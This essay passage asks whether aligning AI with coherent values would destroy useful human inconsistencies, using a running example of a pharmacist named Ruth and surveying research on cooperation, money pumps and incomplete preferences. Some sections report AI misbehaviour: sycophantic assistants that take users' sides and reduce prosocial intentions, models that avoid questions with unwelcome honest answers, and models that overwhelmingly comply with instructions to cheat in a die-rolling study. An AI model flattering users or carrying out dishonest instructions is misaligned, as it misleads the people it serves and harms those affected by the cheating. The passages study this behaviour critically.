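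Agreement seems to do the opposite. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the other study, where people imagined themselves in a written scenario.

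This kind of influence could harm Ruth. If she asks a flattering assistant about Thursday, it may tell her that she did nothing wrong by missing the play, and she may then see less need to explain herself to her daughter. The assistant could be right that her father had to come first and still weaken her sense of what she owed her daughter afterwards.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers an explanation. An AI that selects evidence to fit what a user already believes can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt", even if every piece of evidence is true. In the accompanying experiment, people had to work out the rule behind some numbers, so it supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about moral doubts.

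Newer models may flatter people less openly. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models choose which questions to answer, all of them strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the models would choose such a question in only about 14% of comparisons. They also avoided questions that asked for ethical judgments. Models don't choose their questions in ordinary use, so it isn't clear whether this reluctance affects their advice.

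### Are people becoming less ambivalent, or more alike?

None of these experiments measured ambivalence, and there seems to be no direct evidence about it. Someone who moves towards the middle of Teng and colleagues' scale, or softens a political stance, may have become more ambivalent or more indifferent.

There also seems to be no evidence that AI makes people's moral judgments more alike. The worry is reasonable, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, Russo and colleagues found that models rely on a few common values, and Venerina and colleagues found that people conform to what they take to be an AI. But no experiment has tested these steps together. Sycophancy could even make people's judgments less alike, since an assistant that agrees with everyone would strengthen its users' existing differences.

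An experiment could test both worries at once. Researchers could ask people to rate separately the reasons for and against several choices, then give some of them one shared assistant, others a variety of assistants, and the rest none. After a few months, they could use the Griffin index to check whether people had become less ambivalent, and the spread of answers to check whether people had become more alike. The same data could also show whether people's preferences had become more coherent, which these studies of users didn't test either.

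### Cheating by vague instruction

AI may also make it easier for people to fall short of their own standards. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them 1 cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, with 597 people, some reported their own rolls and others told a machine how to report them.

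| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine given a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine trained on a set of examples that the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and the figures among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the details to the machine instead of spelling out a lie such as "if the roll is 2, report 6".

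The 15% may exaggerate the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the full-accuracy setting counted as honest, so about 14% of people choosing at random would have seemed honest. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The dial also differs from how most people use AI now. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter of the requests were dishonest by the writers' own account, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat outright, even though they were paid to follow instructions, while the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied.

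These experiments measured cheating, which is hypocrisy only if the cheat also professes honesty, and nobody asked participants whether they did. But the proposed motive is close to the self-deception that Batson and colleagues found in people who flipped a coin for the better task and then took it even if they lost. If Ruth's hospital ranked its pharmacists by speed, she could tell an AI assistant to "make my numbers look good," an instruction a human assistant might have asked her to clarify, and still sincerely condemn colleagues who falsify theirs.

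Explicit warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. The most effective warnings were strongly worded bans on the specific form of cheating, placed in the user's own instructions, so someone had to foresee each way people would cheat and write a ban for it.

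## Could consistent values do the same work?

The worry that alignment would destroy something useful rests on three premises:

1. An inconsistency in people's values has a function, so it benefits someone.
2. Alignment would remove the inconsistency.
3. Nothing compatible with coherent values would provide the same benefit.

The evidence that inconsistent values serve useful functions is mixed, and many alignment methods make only the AI's values coherent. But suppose Ruth's mixed feelings about her job do improve her judgment, and an assistant would talk her out of them. She would lose nothing if she could judge just as well without them. The argument for preserving inconsistencies therefore fails wherever a coherent person, or a coherent AI acting for her, could get the same benefit another way. She might describe her options more fully, value open-mindedness directly, or keep a useful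 habit because of its effects.

### Describing the options more fully

The economist Amartya Sen described a guest whose choices seem to go in a circle. Suppose the guest is Ruth. Her host offers her two desserts and will eat whichever one she leaves. Ruth takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. No utility function can describe these choices if there are only three outcomes. One can if the big apple counts as two different outcomes:

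| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Ruth eats the big apple and leaves the orange | 4 |
| Ruth eats the orange | 3 |
| Ruth eats the small apple | 2 |
| Ruth eats the big apple and leaves the small one | 1 |

These scores predict all three choices, and Ruth keeps her manners. The choices of the bird with two minutes left before dark become coherent by the same move.

The philosopher John Broome thought this move was too easy. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down, his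 preferences are transitive.

Any cycle of choices can be redescribed this way. Ruth's three choices between posts A, B and C involve six outcomes of the form "post A when B was available". A utility function that assigns 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each she turned down fits her choices, whatever they were. But an agency could still charge her three fees and leave her in the post she started with. If every redescription is acceptable, transitivity doesn't rule out any choices, and we learn nothing about someone by calling her coherent.

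Broome suggested that theorists could treat outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. He also suggested that they could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference doesn't justify a preference. Both remedies need a view about which preferences are reasonable, and consistency alone doesn't provide one.

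James Dreier preferred to find out what Maurice cares about by asking whether he would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but his answer would show whether the context matters to him. Mamou objects that a reasonable person can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, even after turning down Rome. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes a description of the options as given, and that a separate theory would have to explain which descriptions are right.

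An AI that corrected every apparent cycle might therefore teach Ruth to grab the big apple. If it instead accepted every redescription, it would never help her notice the agency's fees. The AI has to find out whether she cares about the difference between the outcomes, which it can't learn by requiring her preferences to be coherent.

### Open-mindedness without mixed feelings

Ambivalence may help people by making them take in more information, but a person with coherent values also has reason to do that. Suppose resigning is worth 6 to Ruth. Moving to day shifts would be worth 10 if she still found the work interesting and 0 if she didn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she decides now, day shifts are worth 5 on average, so she resigns. If she can first try them for a week and find out, she gets 10 half the time and resigns for 6 otherwise, which averages 8. The trial is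 worth 2 to her, even though she isn't ambivalent.

This only works if she is unsure to the right degree. If she were 95% certain that day shifts would bore her, the trial would be worth only 0.2 and she might not bother. If she were wrong, consistent values wouldn't protect her, but a lingering attraction to day shifts might have led her to try them anyway. Designers could compensate by making an AI value reconsideration for its own sake, so that it rated a decision more highly if Ruth had considered the other side. They would have to decide how much weight to give this, because an assistant that valued it too highly would never let her resign.

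### Benefits that disappear when people aim at them

Some benefits are hard to get on purpose. In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, Jon Elster discusses mental and social states that can arise only as by-products of actions taken for other reasons, because trying to produce them gets in the way. One of his examples is spontaneity. Someone at a party can't be spontaneous by following a plan to be spontaneous.

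If a benefit of inconsistency is like this, a coherent person can't get it simply by deciding to have it, but she may be able to get it indirectly. Many people can't fall asleep by trying, but they can draw the curtains and read a dull book until they forget that they are trying. An indirect plan fails if it requires the person to keep the aim in mind.

Derek Parfit gave a more extreme example in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber tells a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The man expects that even if he obeys, the robber will kill the whole family to get rid of the witnesses. He therefore takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. When the robber threatens the children, the man says he loves them and so the robber should go ahead. Threats can't influence him any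 more, so the robber has little to gain by carrying them out. Parfit argued that it was rational for this man to make himself irrational.

While the drug lasts, the man gets a benefit that he could not have got with his usual good sense, unless he were a superb actor. But he took the drug because of his good sense, and a coherent AI that shared his aims would have given it to him. An agent with coherent values can therefore protect a useful irrationality if it judges the irrationality by its effects. The danger is an AI that treats irrationality as a fault to cure without first considering its effects.

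### Helping without asking the price

Economists have applied a similar idea to moral emotions. In the commitment theory of Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, sympathy and gratitude make people generous even when it isn't in their interest. These emotions also show in ways that are hard to fake, so generous people can find one another and cooperate. A weakness of the theory is that any cheat who learned to fake the signs would do very well. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* suggests that people may also be poor at reading them.

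Such generosity can be coherent, even though economists call it "irrational" because it goes against narrow self-interest. Someone who cares about her friends can have preferences as coherent as a miser's. A player that calculates can also cooperate. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) describes an artificial player that works out what others probably want and values their payoffs to the extent that it believes they are cooperating too. In a simulated evolutionary contest, it beat existing strategies that follow fixed rules.

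Still, people often distrust those who calculate. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, point out that we admire a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, but are wary of one who first asks how long it is. They explain this with a game. In each round, Ruth can help a friend or refuse. Refusing always gains her more in that round, usually a little but sometimes a lot. She can check how much before she decides. The friend sees whether she checked and whether she helped, then stays or leaves.

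Suppose Ruth gains 2 from helping her friend, while refusing gains her 4 in four rounds out of five and 20 in the other. The friend gains 2 when Ruth helps and loses 10 when she refuses. If the friend stays, there is a 75% chance of another round. Ruth's average total depends on what the friend will tolerate.

| What Ruth does | Friend leaves if she asks or refuses | Friend leaves only if she refuses |
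|---|---|---|
| Helps without asking | **8** | 8 |
| Asks, then always helps | 2 | 8 |
| Asks, and refuses when it gains her 20 | 5.6 | **14** |
| Always refuses | 7.2 | 7.2 |

A friend who tolerates questions gives Ruth a reason to ask and then refuse when help matters most. That friend loses 1 on average, while one who insists on help without questions gains 8. Hoffman and colleagues proved that helping without asking is stable when a lasting friendship is worth at least as much to Ruth as the *average* gain from refusing. Here the friendship is worth 8 and the average gain is 7.2. If she did ask, the friendship would have to be worth at least as much as the *largest* gain, which is 20. In their simulations, players could also come to help without asking through learning or imitation, even if they didn't understand why it benefited them.

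Not asking is Ruth's best policy in this game, so a coherent person could follow it too. She needs the friend to be able to tell that she didn't ask. An AI assistant could spoil this by attaching an estimate of the time and expense to every request she received. Her friends would have to assume that she had seen the estimate, even if her values hadn't changed.

### Do people trust those who refuse to calculate?

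*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two experiments. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers timed their decisions. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers placed more trust in people who cooperated this way, and those people were in fact more trustworthy.

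At least one of these findings is now in doubt. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one result from the paper with 1,826 people instead of 735 and found no significant effect. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. They didn't test the paper's other results, which may hold up.

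Another study suggests that people judge calculating people too harshly. In *To know or not to know?*, Capraro and Kuilder (2015) ran an experiment with 1,088 people. Some chose between a fair option, which paid them and another person 20 cents each, and a selfish one, which paid them 30 cents and the other person 10. When participants could decide whether to see the amounts before choosing, about 90% looked. Observers, who earned money for correct guesses, expected the people who looked to choose the selfish option 23 percentage points more often than they did. People who looked were no more selfish than those who were shown the amounts without asking.

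The same researchers then asked 213 people how much they usually try to find out before doing someone a favour. Those who said they found out more gave less of a 10-cent sum to a stranger, but the habit explained only about 3% of the variation in giving. Among observers, 54% expected more generosity from someone who rarely asked, while 26% expected less.

Hoffman and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. But *Registered Replication Report*, which repeated a well-known 2012 experiment, found results consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation.

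Refusing a trade-off might earn trust in the same way that not asking the price does. Earlier studies mostly found that people place more trust in someone who refuses to kill one person to save several than in someone who would do it. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) analysed data from 930 people who had 10 credits to divide between themselves and a partner. Any credits they passed on tripled, and the partner could return some or keep them all.

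Participants first learned how their partner had judged a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital, where a doctor can save a group of patients by letting the gas reach one soldier. Those who would have sacrificed the soldier passed about 2.7 more credits to partners who agreed with them, and those who would have refused passed about 1.5 more to partners who also refused. Since most participants favoured the sacrifice, partners who refused it received less trust on average. Nearly all the choices concerned this one dilemma, but a smaller pilot study with two other dilemmas found the same preference for like-minded partners.

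Refusing may not be a reliable sign of character. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports that people who refused a sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted it, but weren't. People who feel as Ruth does might trust her because she refuses to put a price on her daughter, yet learn little from this about how she would treat them.

Strict rules can also stop people from making false excuses. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models groups in which some members face real hardship and others only pretend to. Suppose 100 people share housework. When their turns come, 20 of them are truly ill or overworked, and 14 of those 20 are reliable, meaning they would return a favour. Trusting someone means giving up 1 point and getting back 2 if they are reliable, so it is worthwhile only if at least half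 of those with accepted excuses are reliable.

It makes sense to go on trusting excused people if one shirker slips through with a false excuse, since 14 of the 21 are reliable (67%), but not if nine do, since the figure is then 14 of 29 (48%). Lie-Panis and colleagues show that a rule with no exceptions can sustain cooperation in some of these cases, though it sometimes makes sick people clean. A coherent person can follow such a rule, and may choose it for its results. Their model also implies that groups can be more flexible when excuses are easy to check. An AI that checked excuses could therefore reduce the need for rigid rules, though people might not want it to look through their medical records.

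### When everyone knows that everyone knows

An AI could also end a useful inconsistency just by mentioning it, without changing anyone's values. Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025) describes the psychologist Steven Pinker's concept of common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Pinker thinks people's relationships depend on common knowledge.

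Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives the example of someone who imitates a coworker in a bar and then notices him standing nearby. Even if the coworker saw everything, the two can pretend nothing happened if he doesn't know that the mimic knows he saw. According to Skeptic's *The Power of Common Knowledge*, people go to great lengths to keep things this way, with methods that include innuendo and "benign hypocrisy".

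Ruth's phone rule could depend on a fiction of this kind. Her daughter has seen her reading messages under the table, and Ruth suspects this, but neither mentions it and they mostly enjoy dinner. Then the assistant on the kitchen shelf remarks that Ruth has opened four messages since they sat down. Neither learns much about the phone, but each now knows that the other knows, so Ruth has to apologise, drop the rule or start an argument.

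Neither protecting Ruth's values from change nor giving the assistant inconsistent values would prevent this. The assistant needs discretion, which is compatible with coherence because coherent values can rank outcomes partly by who knows which facts. It is harder to say how much discretion it needs. The practices Skeptic lists also include veiled bribes and threats, and an assistant that helped keep a drug supplier's hint deniable would be protecting the supplier rather than the patients. On the podcast Rotman Visiting Experts, Pinker said that "genteel hypocrisy" makes social life possible but sometimes gets in the way of business. The same episode mentions the investment firm Bridgewater Associates as a case in which complete openness can backfire. These observations are about people, and there seems to be no experiment on what happens to a family or a workplace when an AI says aloud what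 people usually leave unsaid.

### Which benefits have no substitute?

Ambivalence is the easiest to replace, partly because it needn't make preferences incoherent. Someone with coherent preferences can look for evidence on both sides because the evidence is valuable, and she can truthfully tell a negotiating partner that she sees strong reasons each way. Protection against disappointment is harder to replace. Ruth probably can't make herself want a job less just because she may not get it, so this benefit may be a by-product in Elster's sense. She could protect herself differently by applying for several jobs.

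The effect of making a hypocrite's values consistent depends largely on whether she believes what she says. The households in the recycling model always choose the least burdensome option, so their preferences are already coherent. They rely on concealment, so exposure threatens them more than coherence does. Sincere hypocrites have more to lose, because experiments found that people who believed flattering things about themselves were more convincing. Ruth can't get this advantage by knowingly adopting a false belief. More accurate information would remove it even if values stayed the same, and perhaps only good acting could replace it. But the advantage comes partly at the expense of the people being convinced, so an AI that also served them would have less reason to protect it.

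Coherent values can reproduce most of what commitments lead people to do, such as keeping promises without calculating what they would lose, refusing to sell what they hold sacred, and making amends. The motive is harder to reproduce. If Joseph Raz is right that friendship partly consists in refusing to put a price on it, someone who keeps a friend only because she has calculated that he is worth more than the alternative has lost something. But coherence doesn't require her to calculate, and she can choose her friend every time because she cares about him. Coherent values can't make conflicting promises compatible, however. A strict rule against breaking promises doesn't help Ruth on Thursday either, because she will break it whichever promise she keeps.

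## When is an inconsistency better resolved?

An inconsistency may do more harm than good even if nothing else could provide its benefits. People whose wishes conflict are easier to exploit, and people who treat similar cases differently often do so at someone else's expense. An AI that preserved these inconsistencies would allow such harm to continue.

### One more video

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show mathematically how an online platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can do them no good. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

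In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. Suppose Ruth watches short videos when she gets home from a night shift. While she is interested, each video is worth 2 to her and uses up time that would be worth 1 as sleep. After each video there is an 80% chance that she still wants another, so on average she wants five. Once she has had enough, there is a chance p that the video she has just seen pulls her into the next, which gives her nothing and still loses her 1 in sleep. Her average net benefit from a visit is

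(2 − 1)/(1 − 0.8) − p/(1 − p) = 5 − p/(1 − p).

The forward-looking Ruth can't stop the impulsive one mid-session, but she can predict all this and decide whether to open the app.

| Pull of the videos (p) | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 75% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 83% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | −4, so she stays off the app |

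If the platform can vary only the pull and treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, it will set the pull at 83%. Ruth then watches ten videos and gains nothing. With any more pull, she gives up the app and watches none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising viewing in this way always leaves the user with zero benefit.

The platform couldn't detect the problem from viewing times alone. If it had instead made videos with no pull that kept Ruth interested 90% of the time, she would also have watched ten, but gained 10. The platform shouldn't remove everything that appeals to impulse, either. If more gripping videos were also more enjoyable, with their value rising from 2 towards 3 as the pull increased, Ruth would do best with a pull of about 55%.

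The paper contains no data and assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's real ones. That seems right for crisps, but less so for a workaholic whose forward-looking self resents every evening with friends. Ruth's conflict would also end if her impulsive self won completely and she watched until noon without minding. The objection to the platform is that it serves the side of her that she doesn't endorse, and requiring her preferences to be coherent wouldn't show which side that is.

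### Can a careful chooser avoid the pump?

Someone with circular preferences can escape an ordinary money pump by seeing the offers coming, but Gustafsson describes a series that defeats foresight. Ruth again has post A, and she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agency tells her in advance what it will offer:

- Today she can pay 1 to keep A for good.
- If she refuses, she can switch to B for good tomorrow.
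- If she refuses that too, she can switch to C the day after.
- If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing.

Ruth reasons backwards from the last day, when she would take C because she prefers it to A. She would therefore accept B tomorrow, because refusing it would get her C, and she prefers B to C. Refusing today's offer would then get her B, but she would rather have A, even with the fee, so she pays for a post she could have kept for nothing.

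She could escape by resolving to refuse everything and sticking to her plan. Gustafsson rejects this escape because he thinks only the options still open should guide a choice, and on the last day she prefers C to A. He concludes that circular preferences are irrational, but not that they are dangerous. Few employment agencies would try such a scheme, so Ruth may reasonably decide that a cycle she never has to act on isn't worth fixing. She would have more reason to fix it if she took daily advice from an assistant whose maker had something to sell.

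The case against incomplete preferences is weaker. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes the claim, common in writing about AI risk, that certain theorems show any agent is liable to accept needless losses unless it acts as if it had a utility function. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite and found none that shows this. Several describe which preferences a utility function can represent and don't involve losses. Another does involve losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

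Thornley gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if one of them comes with an extra dollar. Suppose she has the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she could end up with the egg again but a dollar poorer. Thornley recommends a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. If she follows it, she won't take the egg back at a loss after trading it away. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

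Gustafsson thinks that once she has given up the egg, it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does next. He would have her refuse the first swap as a precaution, and he describes a longer series of offers in which someone this cautious pays a dollar at once for fear of losing two later. Thornley's policy also protects against that series, since someone who has refused to lose one dollar will also refuse to lose two. The dispute is therefore about whether past refusals may guide present choices. An AI system needs only a memory and a rule to follow Thornley's policy, so whether philosophers would call the policy rational hardly matters for predicting what such systems will do.

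In the discussion of Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic argued that the gaps wouldn't survive in practice, because such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same options afresh, so one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. Either way, the agent avoids the losses. Ruth can safely leave her promises to her father and daughter unranked as long as she remembers what she has turned down.

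### Treating like cases alike

Reformers have often changed minds by showing people that they treat like cases differently. In July 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in Rochester, New York, that he did not need to prove that slaves were human, because slaveholders already admitted it. Virginia, he said, punished 72 crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of them if a white man did. Southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read, but had no such laws about cattle. Douglass asked his listeners to apply the principles they celebrated every Fourth of July to people they already treated as responsible human beings.

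The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe this kind of argument in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012) and call it moral consistency reasoning. When someone judges two cases differently and another person points out that the cases seem alike in every way that matters, the first person must find a relevant difference or change one of her judgments. The two people don't have to agree on a moral theory first. On Campbell and Kumar's account, emotion and reasoning work together, because her feelings about the two cases clash.

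An AI could be good at noticing inconsistencies that a person would want to fix. Suppose an assistant noticed that Ruth queries doubtful doses for patients who ask questions, but rarely for those who speak little English. If it told her, she would probably be horrified and start checking doses equally for both groups. If it kept quiet to preserve her inconsistency, the patients who speak little English would remain at greater risk of getting a wrong dose.

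Reasoning from consistency shows that one of two conflicting views has to change, but not which one. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice president of the Confederacy, resolved the inconsistency that Douglass had exposed. He declared that the founders had been wrong to assume the races were equal. His values were more consistent than those of a slaveholder who admired the Declaration of Independence, but they were worse. The slaveholder at least kept a standard that Douglass could hold him to. An AI that rewarded people merely for becoming consistent would have rewarded Stephens as much as an abolitionist.

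### Following people's ideals

One way to resolve an inconsistency is to follow people's ideals instead of their habits. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should train AI to be competent, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where users reward something else. They call this a "floor", above which an AI could adapt to the many trade-offs on which reasonable people differ.

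Kazeev and Phan's best evidence concerns AI. People say they want honest, accurate assistants, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan see a similar gap in late-night scrolling, where people choose immediate rewards over longer-term goals, though both authors accept that researchers still dispute how much harm social media does.

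Kazeev and Phan also cite surveys on corruption. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable, and 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. They regard this as a sensible response to bad institutions, not a defect of character. But an AI that helped everyone arrange favours would help keep the institutions bad, even though most people would prefer fair ones. The inconsistency may benefit each person who acts on it but harm the public.

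Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. It reports that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone could believe that and never pay a bribe. The paper has no experiments of its own, and most of its evidence compares what populations accept with its account of what societies need, which reveals little about a person whose own values conflict.

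Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor comes from a particular tradition. They defend it by arguing that one can check accuracy against the facts and competence against results, without asking what a population prefers. They also accept that inflated beliefs about oneself can sustain motivation and well-being. An AI that pursued only good outcomes would discover this and start telling people helpful lies, so Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit that good results can't override. An honest assistant could still choose its emphasis and timing when telling Ruth that she was unlikely to get a promotion, but she might lose some of the confidence that had kept her trying.

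A person's ideals can also be worse than her conduct. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. He writes a letter to Jim's owner, then tears it up. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to argue that people should sometimes let sympathy check their principles. An AI that tried to make Huck's conduct match his stated ideals would have helped him send the letter.

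The law also favored sending the letter. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem and note that most lawbreakers act from self-interest rather than conscience. They could add that laws as unequal as Virginia's fail the test they propose, which requires rules to apply uniformly. That answer would save Jim, but only by appealing to something other than Huck's aspirations.

Kazeev and Phan propose less coherence than their title suggests. Ruth can put her father or her daughter first without being dishonest, getting the facts wrong or breaking the law. Her conflict is therefore one of the trade-offs they would leave to people.

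### Does it matter where a value came from?

If two values conflict and natural selection produced one of them, perhaps that one should give way. Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate the reasoning with a pill in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true (one species is native there), but you have lost your reason for holding it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

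Some debunkers challenge particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the tendency to give animals' suffering less weight than humans'. Others challenge all moral values. Philosophers dispute both kinds of argument, and Dale and Saad don't rely on any of them being sound. They point out that a capable AI will come across these arguments anyway and might change its values in response.

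In their view, training an AI to ignore the arguments probably wouldn't work for long, because a capable system could reconstruct them. Training it to accept some of them could lead it to reject too much. For example, an AI that had correctly learned to distrust prejudice against outsiders because that prejudice came from tribal instincts might dismiss people's special concern for friends and family for the same reason, even if that concern is justified.

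Dale and Saad want AI to err on the side of changing its values too little, provided that people can correct it later. Changing them wrongly could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while changing them correctly wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a group of AIs with different outlooks and letting the group act only when most or all members agree, in the hope that no single argument would mislead them all. This is still a proposal, and members trained on similar data might make the same mistake.

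Debunking gives Ruth little help, because evolution probably shaped her attachments to both her father and her daughter. An argument that discredits one attachment for that reason also discredits the other. Debunking could favour one value over another only if the favoured value had a better source. This might be true for someone torn between revenge and fairness, if she has better reasons for being fair.

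*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes using evolutionary psychology to define "human values" and to predict when people will be wrong about them, for example in conditions unlike those they evolved in. The part about changed conditions is useful even to someone who rejects the definition, because it explains why Ruth's taste for sugar now misleads her without implying that everything she inherited is suspect.

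### Telling the cases apart

An AI deciding whether to protect an inconsistency should first look at who benefits from it and who is harmed. If it harms the person who holds it and a stranger profits, as with the videos, the case for change is strong. If that person benefits and others are harmed, her approval isn't enough to justify keeping it, since many slaveholders were content with their double standard.

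When an inconsistency mainly burdens the person who has it, it matters whether she still endorses it after someone points it out. People disown some inconsistencies at once and defend others. A single answer may be unreliable, because Ruth might defend watching another hour of videos at the end of a night shift but condemn it after a good sleep.

The conditions that made the trait useful may also have disappeared. For example, an appetite for novelty probably did less harm when novelty was scarce. A benefit that appeared only in a laboratory or a simulation may never have existed in Ruth's life.

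Someone could answer these questions and still be biased towards the way people are now. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad either to reduce a trait or to increase it, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour it only because it is familiar.

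Someone who says that people need their mixed feelings should therefore be able to explain why they wouldn't benefit from having more of them. There may be good answers, such as that people have adjusted to the present amount through long experience, or that the change itself might be too disruptive. The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question. It applies equally to a reformer who wants people to be more coherent, but not perfectly so.

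These considerations lead to different verdicts on Ruth's videos, her promises, and a colleague who complains about empty shelves but never restocks them.

| | Videos after a night shift | Promises to father and daughter | Colleague who complains but never restocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The platform | Her father and daughter | The whole shift, if others respond |
| Who pays? | Ruth, in lost sleep | Mostly Ruth, in worry and regret | Whoever does the colleague's share |
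| Does the person endorse it? | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Do the conditions for its usefulness hold? | No | Yes | Only while few people restock |
| Would less of it be better? | Yes | Probably not | Not at first, but later |
| Verdict | Resolve it | Keep it | Tolerate it, then resolve it |

The videos are an easy case because every answer supports resolving the conflict. Ruth wants to stop after about five, and she loses sleep by going on. A stronger pull to keep watching would be worse for her and a weaker one better, so the reversal test raises no difficulty. She should resolve the conflict in favour of sleep, but only because she herself judges that to be better.

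Ruth's promises to her father and her daughter are a different case. Both can rely on her because she feels bound to each of them, and she would be dismayed if an assistant removed either attachment. She might stop making amends for letting one of them down if she felt less bound, and might be unable to choose between them if she felt much more bound. That is a reason to keep her sense of obligation roughly as strong as it is, though it depends on her circumstances and would weaken if worry were making her ill. She can still look for ways to prevent the two promises from conflicting.

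The colleague is the hardest to judge. If hardly anyone restocks the shelves, her complaints may get others to start. In Korman and Vacus's model, cooperation can fail if people are either too hard or too soft on hypocrites, which offers an answer to the reversal test. Once most of the staff are restocking, her complaints add little and her colleagues are doing her work, so they should press her to join in. If the shelves don't need restocking every night, the staff would do better to drop the rule, and nobody would have a reason to put up with her complaints.

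## How can an AI represent preferences that conflict?

If Ruth is better off leaving her promises to her father and her daughter unranked, an AI that serves her needs a way to represent them without ranking them. A single utility function gives every option a number, so it can't leave a pair unranked or represent preferences that form a cycle. Researchers have tried giving an AI several utility functions, teaching it preferences one pair at a time, and having it simulate a negotiation between parts of a person. These methods all keep some record of a conflict, but they may not preserve whatever good the conflict did. When a method doesn't pick a single option, somebody also has to make the choice.

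### Several utility functions

A set of utility functions can describe someone with incomplete preferences. One option ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If the functions disagree, neither option ranks above the other. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) cites work by economists on such preferences going back to Robert Aumann in 1962.

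Suppose Ruth has one function for her career and another for her family, each scored out of 10.

| Option | Career | Family | Does another option beat it? | Is it best on either function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on nights | 9 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Move to days | 6 | 7 | No | No |
| Work part-time nights | 5 | 5 | Yes, moving to days | No |
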